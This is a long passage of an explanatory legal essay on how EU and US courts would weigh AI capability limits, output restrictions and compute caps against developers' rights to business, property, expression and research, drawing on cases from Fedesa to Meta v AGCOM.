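# Fundamental rights and mandatory limits on AI capabilities, outputs and computing power

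## The three kinds of limit and the tests courts apply

Fundamental rights are guarantees in constitutions and treaties that bind the state, so a court can set aside a law that breaches them. Companies, like individuals, hold many of these rights. When a government restricts artificial intelligence, developers can therefore challenge the restriction in court, usually as a breach of their freedom to do business, their property, their freedom of expression or their freedom of research. Citizens can also challenge it if it stops them from reading or writing something, and some instead go to court to make the state protect them from AI. Judges in Europe and the United States decide such cases with tests they developed for other subjects, such as hormones in cattle, stored telephone records and the burning of a draft card. Few courts have yet applied those tests to a limit on AI, so much of the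 law on the subject rests on analogy with earlier cases.

### What governments can limit

A government can regulate what an AI model is able to do, what it produces, or how much computing goes into making it.

A capability limit is a rule that forbids developing or releasing a model that can do a specified thing, or requires official approval first. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a narrow one, which bars companies from selling systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. That ban depends on a system's purpose as much as its abilities. Requiring approval for general-purpose models remains a proposal in both Europe and the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines such a scheme for the United States, called approval regulation. A developer would have to show that a model is safe before a regulator allowed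 the project to proceed, much as American agencies approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Approval would be needed to train a model, to release its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and to offer access through an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

An output restriction forbids a system from producing certain content, even if the underlying model can produce it. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, is an example. A provider can often comply by putting a filter between the model and the user, without changing the model. A filtering duty goes further by requiring the provider to detect and block the content automatically. Filters are a poor way to comply with a capability limit, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without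 the filters.

Limits on computing power are either thresholds or caps. Both are measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed, and neither the EU nor the United States has enacted one. A cap prohibits part of an activity that a threshold only makes more expensive. A judge weighing burden against benefit would therefore find a much heavier burden on the developer in a dispute over a cap.

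### The rights that claimants invoke

In the EU, the main catalogue is the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It binds EU institutions in everything they do but, according to the European Commission's *Know your rights*, binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. Four of its articles matter most to developers. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Article 13 keeps the arts and scientific research "free of constraint". The official explanation, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, derives this freedom from the freedoms of thought and expression and allows the same limits on it as on expression. Article 16 recognises a freedom to run a business, but only in line with EU law and national laws and practices. The agency's *Article 16* traces this freedom to earlier judgments on economic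 activity and freedom of contract. Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property.

Only some of these rights appear in the AI Act's own list, in Recital 48. The table of that list in Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, includes expression and intellectual property but neither research nor the freedom to conduct a business. The omission does not reduce developers' protection, since the Charter applies to EU legislation whether or not a recital mentions the right. The recital concerns harm that high-risk AI systems may do to people, so the drafters had little reason to think of the companies' rights.

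The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty with its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 10 protects expression, and Article 1 of Protocol 1, an addition to the original text, protects possessions. The Convention has no article on business or science. The EU has not joined the Convention, but under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect it more strongly.

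Claimants in the United States rely on three constitutional amendments. The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. The Fifth bars the federal government, and the Fourteenth bars the states, from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fifth also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Fourteenth guarantees the equal protection of the laws, which the Supreme Court has extended to the federal government.

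### Article 52(1) of the Charter, step by step

Most Charter rights can yield to other interests under the conditions in Article 52(1) (European Union, 2012). A measure that restricts a right is an interference, and it breaches the right only if it cannot be justified under that article. A limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Subject to the principle of proportionality, it must also be necessary and genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights and freedoms of others. Lenaerts (2012), then a judge of the Court of Justice, the highest EU court, and later its president, takes the conditions in this order in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*.

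*Digital Rights Ireland*, decided in April 2014, illustrates the steps. The Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, a 2006 EU law that required telephone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years, so that the police could consult them.

The limitation must be provided for by law. A vague statute can fail this requirement because people must be able to tell how far the restriction reaches. A law that banned "unsafe" models and let an official decide what the word meant would be open to challenge. The directive did have a legal form, and its lack of clear and precise rules counted against it later, under the necessity test.

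A limit must also respect the essence of the right. *Making the Essence of Fundamental Rights Real*, a commentary on the Court's 2015 *Schrems* judgment, describes the essence as an inviolable core, which means that no public interest can justify a measure that destroys it. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court held that the essence of privacy had survived because the companies stored records about communications and not their content. In *Schrems*, it annulled the Safe Harbour decision, under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. *Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* treats that case as one in which the rights to private life and to judicial protection lost their essence. Lawyers disagree about how much this condition adds. In Germany, where the notion originated, scholars still argue over whether it is a practical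 test or only a declaration, and a measure that wiped out a right would normally fail on proportionality anyway. For AI, the condition would matter most to a rule that ended an activity outright. A compute threshold plainly leaves the freedom to do business and research intact, though a very low cap might not.

The aim of a limit is seldom hard to justify. The Court readily accepted the fight against serious crime as an aim, and it would probably accept public safety or the protection of children as reasons for limiting AI.

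The suitability test is not much harder to meet. A measure must contribute to its aim but need not achieve it completely. Critics of the directive pointed out that criminals could use anonymous means of communication, and the Court answered that this made retention less effective but not unsuitable. A regulator could give the same answer to the objection that determined people will evade an AI rule.

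The directive failed the necessity test, which requires the legislature to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. It covered practically the entire European population, whether or not the people whose data was kept had any link to a crime. The IHRC, Ireland's human rights commission, summarised the other defects at the time: the directive referred only to "serious crime" without an objective criterion, the retention period was imprecise, there was a real risk of abuse, and nothing obliged the companies to keep the data inside the EU. The Court held that the legislature had failed to confine the interference to what was strictly necessary, but not that the police could never use such records.

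The last test is fair balance, also called proportionality in the strict sense. Even the mildest effective measure fails if its harm to the right outweighs the public benefit. In practice, judges often assess fair balance as part of the necessity test.

### The same steps, lenient and strict

A court can go through all of this and still hardly review the law. The classic example is the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa* after the animal-health federation that brought it. It concerned a European directive banning five hormones from livestock farming. The federation and several manufacturers argued that science had shown the hormones to be safe, that a ban would be unenforceable and lead to a black market, that consumer information would be enough, and that traders stood to lose a great deal of money.

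The Court listed the conditions in full: a ban must be appropriate and necessary, the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. But it applied them loosely. Because the treaty gave the legislature wide discretion over agricultural policy, the Court would intervene only if the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". It did not examine the science, because national authorities had assessed the hormones differently and that disagreement was enough to let the legislature choose a ban. It reasoned that partial authorisation would have required costly controls of uncertain effect, and that the aims could justify "even substantial negative financial consequences" for traders.

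The passage on science is useful to governments that want precautionary rules on AI, because experts also disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2016 the Court used the same formula to uphold the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes, which weakens the objection that its leniency was tied to agricultural policy. The ban rested on the Union's power to harmonise the internal market, and Lewis and colleagues note that the AI Act rests on that power too, alongside the Union's competence over data protection.

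In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court applied the steps strictly. The English judgment *Davis & Ors v SSHD* reproduces the key passage, which lists what can narrow the legislature's discretion: the area concerned, the nature of the right, the nature and seriousness of the interference, and the object of the measure. Because data retention interfered gravely with private life, the Court said review "should be strict". *Privacy is More Than Just a Seven-Letter Word*, a commentary on the case, describes the judgment as part of the Court's longer change from an economic court towards a constitutional one. That change is only partial, as the menthol case came two years later.

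Which of the two intensities of review applies depends heavily on which right the claimant can invoke and how seriously the measure interferes with it. A developer who complains only of cost and lost sales can expect review close to that in *Fedesa*, and so has a strong incentive to describe the rule as an interference with expression or research. A citizen whose private messages are scanned by a filter is more likely than the developer to get review like that in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

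### "Necessary in a democratic society"

In European expression cases, restrictions must also satisfy Article 10(2) of the Convention, which Legal Guide's *Free Speech Limits* reprints. They must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a closed list of aims. These are national security, territorial integrity and public safety; the prevention of disorder or crime; the protection of health or morals and of the reputation or rights of others; the confidentiality of information; and the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. Article 52(1) of the Charter refers more broadly to objectives of general interest. The closed list also constrains EU law, because limits on Article 11 of the Charter may not exceed those that Article 10(2) permits, as a note on *Article 11* from a media-freedom resource centre points out. An AI law that restricted expression to protect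 domestic firms from foreign competitors would be hard to justify under any of the listed aims.

The Strasbourg court takes "necessary" to mean that a restriction meets a pressing social need. The state must give relevant and sufficient reasons, and the restriction must be proportionate to its aim. The court also leaves national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation. The width of this margin often decides the outcome, as two early British cases show. In *Handyside* (1976), the police had seized a schoolbook that gave frank advice about sex. The court found no breach because ideas of morality differ between countries and national authorities know their own society better than international judges do. In *Sunday Times* (1979), the English courts had barred a newspaper from publishing an article about the drug thalidomide while lawsuits against its maker were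 pending. The Strasbourg court allowed a narrower margin because European countries largely agree on what the impartiality of the judiciary requires, and it found a breach by eleven votes to nine. In later cases the margin has been narrow for political speech and wider for commercial speech, which would matter a good deal to a company whose AI product generates both.

The court is more lenient on property. Article 1 of Protocol 1 requires a state to strike a fair balance between the general interest and the owner's interests. Since *James v United Kingdom* (1986), a case about long leases on London houses, the court has accepted a legislature's view of the public interest unless it is manifestly without reasonable foundation. This test is close in effect to the one in *Fedesa*.

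### Levels of scrutiny in the United States

The First Amendment has no clause like Article 52(1), and its words allow no exceptions. American judges therefore had to decide for themselves when limits are justified, which they did by sorting laws into levels of scrutiny. European courts adjust the strictness of one test as a case unfolds, whereas an American court tends to choose a level of scrutiny near the start, after which the result is often predictable.

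Courts review ordinary economic regulation under the rational basis test, which requires a legitimate purpose and a rational connection between the law and that purpose. As Mark and Scher explain, a judge need not ask why the legislature actually acted, since any conceivable justification is enough. Courts have applied this standard to limits on the freedom of contract since the late 1930s, and the government nearly always wins.

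Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, restricting neither much more nor much less speech than that interest requires. The court presumes the law is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it meets the test. Few laws survive, but in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, remarking that narrow tailoring does not mean perfect tailoring.

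Intermediate scrutiny lies between the two, and the version that matters most for technology comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and he argued that the law against destroying draft cards punished his message. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and laid down a formula for laws that regulate conduct and burden expression along the way. Such a law stands if

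- it lies within the government's constitutional power,
- it furthers an important or substantial interest,
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression, and
- the incidental burden on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

The Court has since read the last condition less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about the volume of concerts in New York's Central Park, it held that the government need not choose the least restrictive means so long as the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Court applied this kind of review and upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It assumed, without deciding, that the law affected the company's speech.

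Once a law burdens speech, the level of scrutiny depends mainly on whether the law targets content. In Mark and Scher's examples, a ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements is content-based and gets strict scrutiny, while a ban on all televised announcements after ten in the evening regulates time and medium and gets intermediate scrutiny. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a town had set different size limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs that directed people to events such as a church service. The Court held the code content-based on its face, regardless of the town's motives, and struck it down. *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) concerned a rule that treated a sign differently if it advertised something located elsewhere. An inspector has to read the sign to apply that rule, but the Court found it content-neutral because it depended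 on location, not topic or message.

By analogy, the three kinds of AI limit differ in how closely they resemble content-based rules. A compute threshold is set in arithmetic operations and is the same for a poetry model and a protein model. An output restriction specifies forbidden content, which makes it content-based. Capability limits are harder to classify because a regulator can describe the same rule as control of a dangerous function or as control of what a machine may write. A court would first have to settle coverage, meaning whether code, weights or output count as expression at all. If they do not, and no other fundamental right is at stake, the law needs only a rational basis.

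### A duty to test, in both systems

A modest measure might require anyone who trains a general-purpose model above a compute threshold to test, before releasing it, whether it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and to send the results to a regulator. The developer could then release the model whatever the results.

In the EU the developer could invoke the freedom to conduct a business, because testing takes money and time. A clear definition of the tests and the models they cover would satisfy the legal basis requirement. Mandatory testing would leave the essence of the right intact, since the developer could still sell models, and public safety is clearly a legitimate aim. The developer would argue that testing is unsuitable because it misses abilities that users later find, but a court that follows *Fedesa* would need more than that to find the measure manifestly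 inappropriate. The developer has a better argument on necessity, since a legislature could rely on voluntary testing or on reports after release. But a report after release comes too late if someone has already copied the weights, and the *Fedesa* court let the legislature reject consumer information as a substitute for a ban. The threshold also helps the government on necessity, because it spares small developers.

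The outcome would be less certain if a university research group persuaded the Court that the duty seriously interfered with research or expression, because the Court would then apply strict review. The judges would look for objective criteria, limits on who sees the results and some treatment of low-risk cases, all of which they found lacking in the Data Retention Directive. A well-drafted statute could include all three, so the duty would probably still stand.

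In the United States, the same duty might not trigger First Amendment review. The duty does not forbid any output or stop any release, so a court could treat it as a product-safety rule and require only a rational basis. If the court found an incidental burden on speech, it would apply the *O'Brien* test. Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, preventing biological attacks is an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions, and the burden of testing is small.

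A developer's best hope would be to persuade the court to apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call safety tests content-based, because the tests consist of text and the examiner marks the model's answers on their content. *Austin* weakens the argument that a test is content-based merely because someone must read the answers, though a test for weapons instructions does single out a topic. Critics could add that developers will retrain their models to pass, which may change what the models write about other things. Mark and Scher reply that the tests target dangerous conduct, not opinions, and suggest that legislators base them on risk categories OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, to show narrow tailoring. This is a prediction by scholars who favour restricting dangerous models, and no judgment on AI testing supports it. A duty to publish the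 results would raise a separate objection, since the First Amendment limits laws that compel people to speak.

If the statute let the regulator refuse release, the American analysis would change far more than the European one. A European court would apply the same steps, but the state would have a more serious interference to justify, and Article 10 of the Convention expressly lets states license broadcasting, television and cinema. In the United States, the duty would become a licensing requirement. If releasing a model counts as speech, that requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens, and American courts distrust such rules more than almost any others.

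## Freedom to conduct a business and property: the developer's economic claims

A developer that objects to an AI law will often argue first that the law raises its costs, delays a release or closes off a market. In the EU, these claims fall under Article 16 of the Charter, the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17, the right to property. Judges readily accept that a burdensome law interferes with Article 16, but they usually find the interference justified.

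### A right that is easy to invoke

Article 16 covers the freedom to carry on an economic or commercial activity, freedom of contract, and free competition. Freedom of contract includes choosing one's business partners and setting one's prices. An interference with Article 16 is easy to show. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the Court of Justice found one in a website-blocking order that could cost an internet provider a significant sum, disturb the organisation of its business or require complex technical solutions. In *Amazon v Commission* (2025), the General Court described the duties of very large online platforms in the same way, but upheld them. Most serious AI rules would also fit this description, since testing, documentation and incident reporting take money, staff and engineering.

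*The origins and development of Article 16 of the Charter* (Hogan, 2024) traces the freedom to conduct a business to the drafting of the Charter in 2000. The Charter was the first international human rights instrument to recognise this freedom. Early drafts protected the freedom to pursue an occupation. Delegates associated with the European People's Party, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, successfully pressed for a separate article on business. At the last moment, the drafting committee added the reference to EU and national law so that nobody could read the freedom as unconditional.

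### Why most claims fail

The Court gave that qualification legal effect in *Sky Österreich* (2013), which IPPT's *Sky Osterreich v ORF* (2013) reproduces in full. In August 2009 the pay-television company Sky bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria, and it put its licence and production costs at several million euros a year. ORF, the public broadcaster, agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute for news reports. But an EU directive gave every broadcaster the right to use short extracts in news reports and limited the payment to the extra cost of providing access to the signal. After Austria put this into law, its regulator found that the extra cost was zero, so Sky had to give a competitor access for free. The German and Austrian constitutional courts had already held such free access disproportionate under their own constitutions.

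The Court of Justice agreed that the rule interfered with Sky's freedom of contract, because Sky could not choose its customer or its price. It then found the wording of Article 16 weaker than that of the other freedoms in the same chapter of the Charter, and closer to that of some provisions in the chapter on social rights. Public authorities may therefore subject business to a "broad range of interventions" in the public interest, and judges must take account of this when they apply the proportionality test.

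The Court's treatment of Sky's arguments shows how much difference this makes. Sky had kept the core of its freedom, because it could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights. A milder rule would have made ORF contribute to the price Sky had paid, but the Court accepted that a higher fee might deter poorer broadcasters from reporting at all. In assessing fair balance, the Court noted that extracts could last no more than ninety seconds and appear only in general news programmes, and that a company could allow for the rule when it negotiated the price of the rights. Developers could expect the same answer, because a company that knows about a testing duty before it trains a model can budget for the cost.

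Other businesses have also lost. Hogan collects cases in which a German wine producer could not call its wine "easily digestible", and Ryanair had to provide meals and a hotel for a passenger stranded in Portugal for a week after a volcanic eruption. The Court told Ryanair that consumer protection can justify even substantial economic losses, much as it had told the hormone manufacturers in *Fedesa*. Health, safety and consumer protection are also the usual aims of AI laws.

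### The claims that succeeded

In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), the Court held that new collective agreements for local government could not bind Parkwood, a private company that could take no part in negotiating them. Parkwood had taken over a leisure services business that the London borough of Lewisham had earlier contracted out, and the employees' contracts tied their pay to those agreements. An EU directive on transfers of businesses allowed member states to protect employees more generously than it required. But the Court reasoned that a company must be able to assert its interests effectively when its employees' working conditions are negotiated, and that binding Parkwood to the new agreements would limit its freedom to conduct a business seriously enough to threaten the essence of that right.

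*AGET Iraklis* (2016) concerned a Greek cement maker, 89 per cent owned by the French group Lafarge, that planned to close a plant and dismiss more than 200 people. Under Greek law, the labour minister could block mass redundancies after considering conditions in the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The Court accepted that a state may require employers to notify an authority of planned redundancies and may let that authority oppose them. It held that such a scheme leaves the essence of the freedom to conduct a business intact and can be a proportionate way to protect workers.

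The Greek scheme failed because of its criteria. The Court rejected the interests of the national economy as a justification, because a purely economic aim cannot justify restricting a fundamental freedom under the EU treaties. The other two criteria had a legitimate aim but were so general that employers could not know in what objective circumstances the minister might refuse. The right to appeal to a court did not fix this, since the judges would have had no precise criteria to apply either. Greece's economic crisis did not change the Court's conclusion.

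In both cases the company had lost control of a basic decision, what to pay its staff or whether to close a plant, and could neither influence nor predict the result. This mattered much more than the cost of the rule. Both cases also concerned national law, and Hogan notes that the Court is far more sceptical of national consumer rules than of EU rules with the same aim. The Court had earlier relied on Article 16 in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), when it ruled against an order requiring an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic.

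The Greek veto is the closest analogy to an AI licensing scheme, because both let an official block a decision fundamental to the company. A statute that let a ministry refuse a model's release because "society is not ready" would face the same objection. If the ministry could refuse only when a model exceeded a stated score on a published test, the company would know when refusal was possible. Hogan doubts that precision was really the Court's concern, since a long and detailed list of grounds might leave an employer just as unsure of the outcome. She suspects the judges wanted the power to be narrower as well as clearer. If she is right, a licensing scheme with exact but very broad grounds for refusal would still be at risk.

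### *Meta v AGCOM*

The Court returned to Article 16 on 12 May 2026, in a dispute between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026) sets out the main passages. A 2019 EU copyright directive gave press publishers rights over the online use of their articles. The Italian law implementing it entitles them to fair payment from platforms. A platform must negotiate, must not make a publisher's content less visible in search results during the talks, and must provide the data needed to calculate the payment. AGCOM sets the criteria for the payment, fixes the amount if the parties cannot agree, and can fine a platform that withholds data.

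The Belgian government doubted that the Charter applied, because it thought parts of the Italian law went beyond the directive. The Court answered that a state that transposes a directive into national law is always implementing EU law. It then defined an interference with Article 16 as any measure with a "sufficiently direct and significant effect" on the freedom to pursue a trade, and described a duty to contract as a substantial limitation. It found that the data duty, the visibility rule and AGCOM's powers over both limited that freedom.

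The Court nevertheless allowed the law, on conditions. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free, platforms must not have to pay for anything unrelated to their use of the articles, and the duties and fines must be proportionate. The Court also took the weak wording of Article 16 into account in its final balancing. It weighed intellectual property and the freedom of the media, which it called one of the foundations of a democratic society, against the freedom to conduct a business, which it noted is open to a broad range of interventions.

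The ruling extends what *Sky Österreich* allowed. Sky had to tolerate ninety-second extracts, whereas Meta must negotiate, disclose data and accept a price that a regulator may set. By analogy, a state could probably require an AI developer to give a regulator the information it needs to supervise a model, and fine the developer for refusing. The condition on payment might matter more to developers, because a general levy on AI companies to fund newspapers, owed whether or not they had used any articles, would fall outside what the Court approved.

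### A weak right or a deregulatory one

Some scholars think Article 16 loses to almost any other right. Raffiotta (2025), in *Shaping Europe's Digital Future Through a Change of Perspective*, finds that the Court tends to prefer privacy and expression to economic rights in digital cases, citing its judgments on search engines, data transfers and illegal posts. He considers this a risk for the single market. He reports that compliance can cost a small company up to 12 per cent of its revenue in the EU, against 5 per cent in the United States. A developer could use such figures to argue that digital regulation as a whole has become too burdensome, but a court reviews one law at a time, and the figures do not show how much any single law adds.

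Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, objects to treating Article 16 as a lesser right. She argues that AI companies hold fundamental rights like anyone else, and that the urgency of regulating AI does not by itself justify restricting those rights. Writing before the AI Act was final, she credited its drafters with attention to legal certainty and small companies, but found some provisions too rigid.

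Labour lawyers worry about the opposite danger. Hogan argues that once the Court accepts nearly any business decision as the exercise of a fundamental right, the state must justify every rule that affects it. In *AGET Iraklis*, she argues, the Greek legislature had already weighed the interests of workers and employers, and the Court overrode the result. *Freedom to Conduct a Business and EU Labour Law* (2018) treats the power to regulate dismissals as the core of labour law's protective function, which is why the case alarmed the field. In *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law*, Gill-Pedro describes a shift from older case law that suggested a freedom from domination, meaning subjection to someone else's arbitrary power, to newer case law that suggests a freedom from any interference, which leaves national democracies less room to regulate.

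A post on Transformative Private Law, however, argues that Article 16 is not inherently deregulatory, and Eurac Research's *The 16th of All EU-r rights* finds no sign in the case law that the freedom to conduct a business now ranks above social rights.

The two readings are more compatible than their tone suggests. In Hogan's own survey, businesses lose to consumers and often win against workers, so a law's aim may predict the outcome better than the size of the burden. If that pattern holds, an AI law meant to protect users or public health would be fairly safe under Article 16, while a national law requiring official consent before a company replaced staff with AI would be much more vulnerable to challenge. But the pattern rests on a few defeats, and *AGET Iraklis* left states free to pass a better-drafted veto.

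### Property in Europe

Article 17 of the Charter distinguishes between depriving someone of property and regulating its use. The state may deprive an owner of property only in the public interest, under a law, and with fair compensation in good time. It may regulate use as far as the general interest requires, and the article does not mention compensation for regulation. A developer seeking compensation will therefore try to show that a limit amounts to deprivation.

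A developer relying on Article 17 must first show that it has a possession. In *Sky Österreich* the Court confined the article to rights that have an asset value and give their holder an "established legal position", and excluded mere commercial opportunities. Article 17 therefore does not protect forecast sales of a future product. A trained model is a better candidate, since its owner can sell it, license it or borrow against it. But Sky's football rights had an asset value too, and Sky still lost. It had signed its contract in August 2009, when the directive had been in force for twenty months, so the contract could not give it a right to charge more than the directive allowed, even though Austria had until December to transpose the directive.

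Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest, exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) calls this reasoning a kind of "logical inversion", because the court used the limit Sky was challenging as proof that Sky had no property. The criticism is fair, because if an earlier law always defines what the buyer acquires, no later buyer can test that law against the right to property. The judgment still stands, however, so a developer that trains a model after a limit has entered into force may have no property claim against it.

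Since *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights has similarly separated deprivation of possessions from control of their use under Article 1 of Protocol 1. Deprivation without reasonable compensation is normally a breach, but a state can often control use without paying. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2000), a firearms dealer complained that Britain's handgun ban had ruined part of its business. The state had offered compensation for surrendered guns but not for lost trade, and the court rejected the complaint without a full hearing. The court did find a breach in *Vékony v Hungary* (2015), where a family shop lost its tobacco licence when the state reorganised the trade with a short transition and no compensation.

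Much of what an AI developer owns, above all its model weights and training methods, is valuable because it is secret. Article 17(2) protects intellectual property, and an EU directive of 2016 protects trade secrets against theft and misuse, but the directive allows laws that require disclosure to public authorities. A duty to show secrets to a regulator leaves most of their value intact if the regulator must keep them confidential, as the AI Act requires. Compulsory publication would permanently destroy that value, so the state would need far stronger reasons for it.

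### The United States

American companies have no equivalent of Article 16. For about four decades the Supreme Court protected freedom of contract through the due process clauses, and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. It abandoned that approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington state. A year later, in *Carolene Products*, it let Congress ban interstate shipments of skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat. In *Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963) it upheld a Kansas law that barred everyone except lawyers from the business of debt adjustment, and refused to consider whether the law was wise. Under this rational-basis review, a developer can hardly win by showing that an AI rule is costly or that a milder one would do. A European court would at least examine both arguments, even if it rejected them.

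The remaining basis for economic claims is the Takings Clause, the Fifth Amendment's compensation rule. Under the general test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city's landmarks commission refused to let the railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The company lost because it could keep using the terminal as it always had and earn a reasonable return.

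Owners have stronger claims when the government enters or seizes their property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a Californian rule allowing union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the rule took away the farmers' right to exclude people and was therefore a taking, with no need for *Penn Central* balancing. A developer could cite the case against a law that stationed outsiders in its offices. However, the Court said the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, and an AI inspection scheme would probably take that form.

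Trade secrets can also count as property under this clause. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of test data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that there could be a taking only for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. Companies that submitted data after the rules changed knew the terms, much as Sky bought its football rights when the directive was already in force.

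### A ban on a model that already exists

A company might finish training a model in March, and in June a new statute might forbid anyone to offer the public a model that, on a published test, gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company's model fails the test, but the company may keep the weights, study the model and sell its other products. No court has decided such a case, so the likely result has to be inferred by analogy.

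In the EU, the statute plainly interferes with Article 16. Its published test meets the *AGET Iraklis* objection, and the essence of the right survives because the company can still do business. The company's best argument would be that the statute is unnecessary because the legislature rejected milder measures, such as screening customers or putting filters on the company's own servers. A court that followed *Fedesa* would probably accept the answer that users defeat filters and that one failure could be catastrophic. The loss would be much harsher if the company had nothing else to sell, but the Court of Justice has tolerated very large losses where public health was at stake.

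The property claim is stronger here than in *Sky Österreich*, since the company made its investment before the rule existed. The company would still have to show that a ban on one use amounts to a deprivation. It keeps the weights, and the handgun case suggests that loss of trade is not enough. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice even allowed the authorities to order the destruction of fish stocks to stop disease, without compensation for the farmers. A fair transition would help the state defend the ban, as the Hungarian tobacco case shows. The AI Act gave providers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 two years to comply with its duties, but a legislature that fears an imminent attack could hardly wait that long.

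An American court would quickly reject the due process claim, because preventing biological attacks is a rational purpose. For a takings claim under *Penn Central*, the company could point to a severe loss and to money it had spent before the law changed. The government would reply that anyone who trains such a model expects regulation, and it could cite two precedents. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those acquired legally before the ban, was not a taking, because owners could still keep the objects or give them away. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land, the Court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new rules may make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. The company could answer that it uses the model to provide a service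 and does not sell it, so the model is more like a factory than inventory. Even if a court accepted this, the usual remedy is compensation, so the ban would stay in force.

The result could change if the government did more than forbid deployment. If it demanded a copy of the weights for its own use, the company could rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that raisin growers were entitled to compensation when a federal scheme made them hand over part of their crop. An order to delete the weights because they are dangerous would be harder to challenge. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court allowed Virginia to cut down a landowner's cedar trees without paying for their value, because the trees carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards.

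## Whose expression AI output, code and model weights might be

To get stricter review than its economic claims would receive, a developer must show that the thing restricted is somebody's expression, or something people have a right to read. This is harder to show for a chatbot's answer than for a newspaper article, because no person composed the answer. Any right in the answer might belong to the system, the developer, the user who wrote the prompt or the person who receives it. Model weights are also harder to defend as expression than source code. American judges protect source code, which programmers write and read, but a trained model consists largely of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret.

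### The system

In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that nothing in existing American law ruled out free speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI. The First Amendment mentions speech but not speakers, and corporations, which are not people either, already invoke it. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* replied in 2024 with an argument that does not depend on whether machines have minds. It argues that the Constitution gives free speech rights only to humans within the country's legal and territorial jurisdiction, and that corporations have them only because the people behind them do. An AI therefore lacks these rights, as most of the world's population does. Salib accepts that the law could change.

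The closest American precedent is *Miles v. City Council* (1983), in which a couple in Augusta, Georgia, objected to buying a business licence to collect money from people who wanted to hear their cat talk. The appeals court said in a footnote that the cat was not a person and had no free speech claim. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) cite the case in *Intentionally Unintentional* and also argue that the output of current models is not speech because the models have no intention to communicate. The European Court of Human Rights would be unlikely to reach that question, because only people, groups of people and non-governmental organisations can bring a complaint there.

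### The developer

A developer can argue that it shapes what its model writes. Its staff choose the training data, reward some answers over others, and set rules about tone and forbidden subjects. A similar argument worked for Google in *Search King v. Google Technology* (2003). An advertising company sued after Google lowered its ranking, and a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case because it regarded the rankings as Google's opinions.

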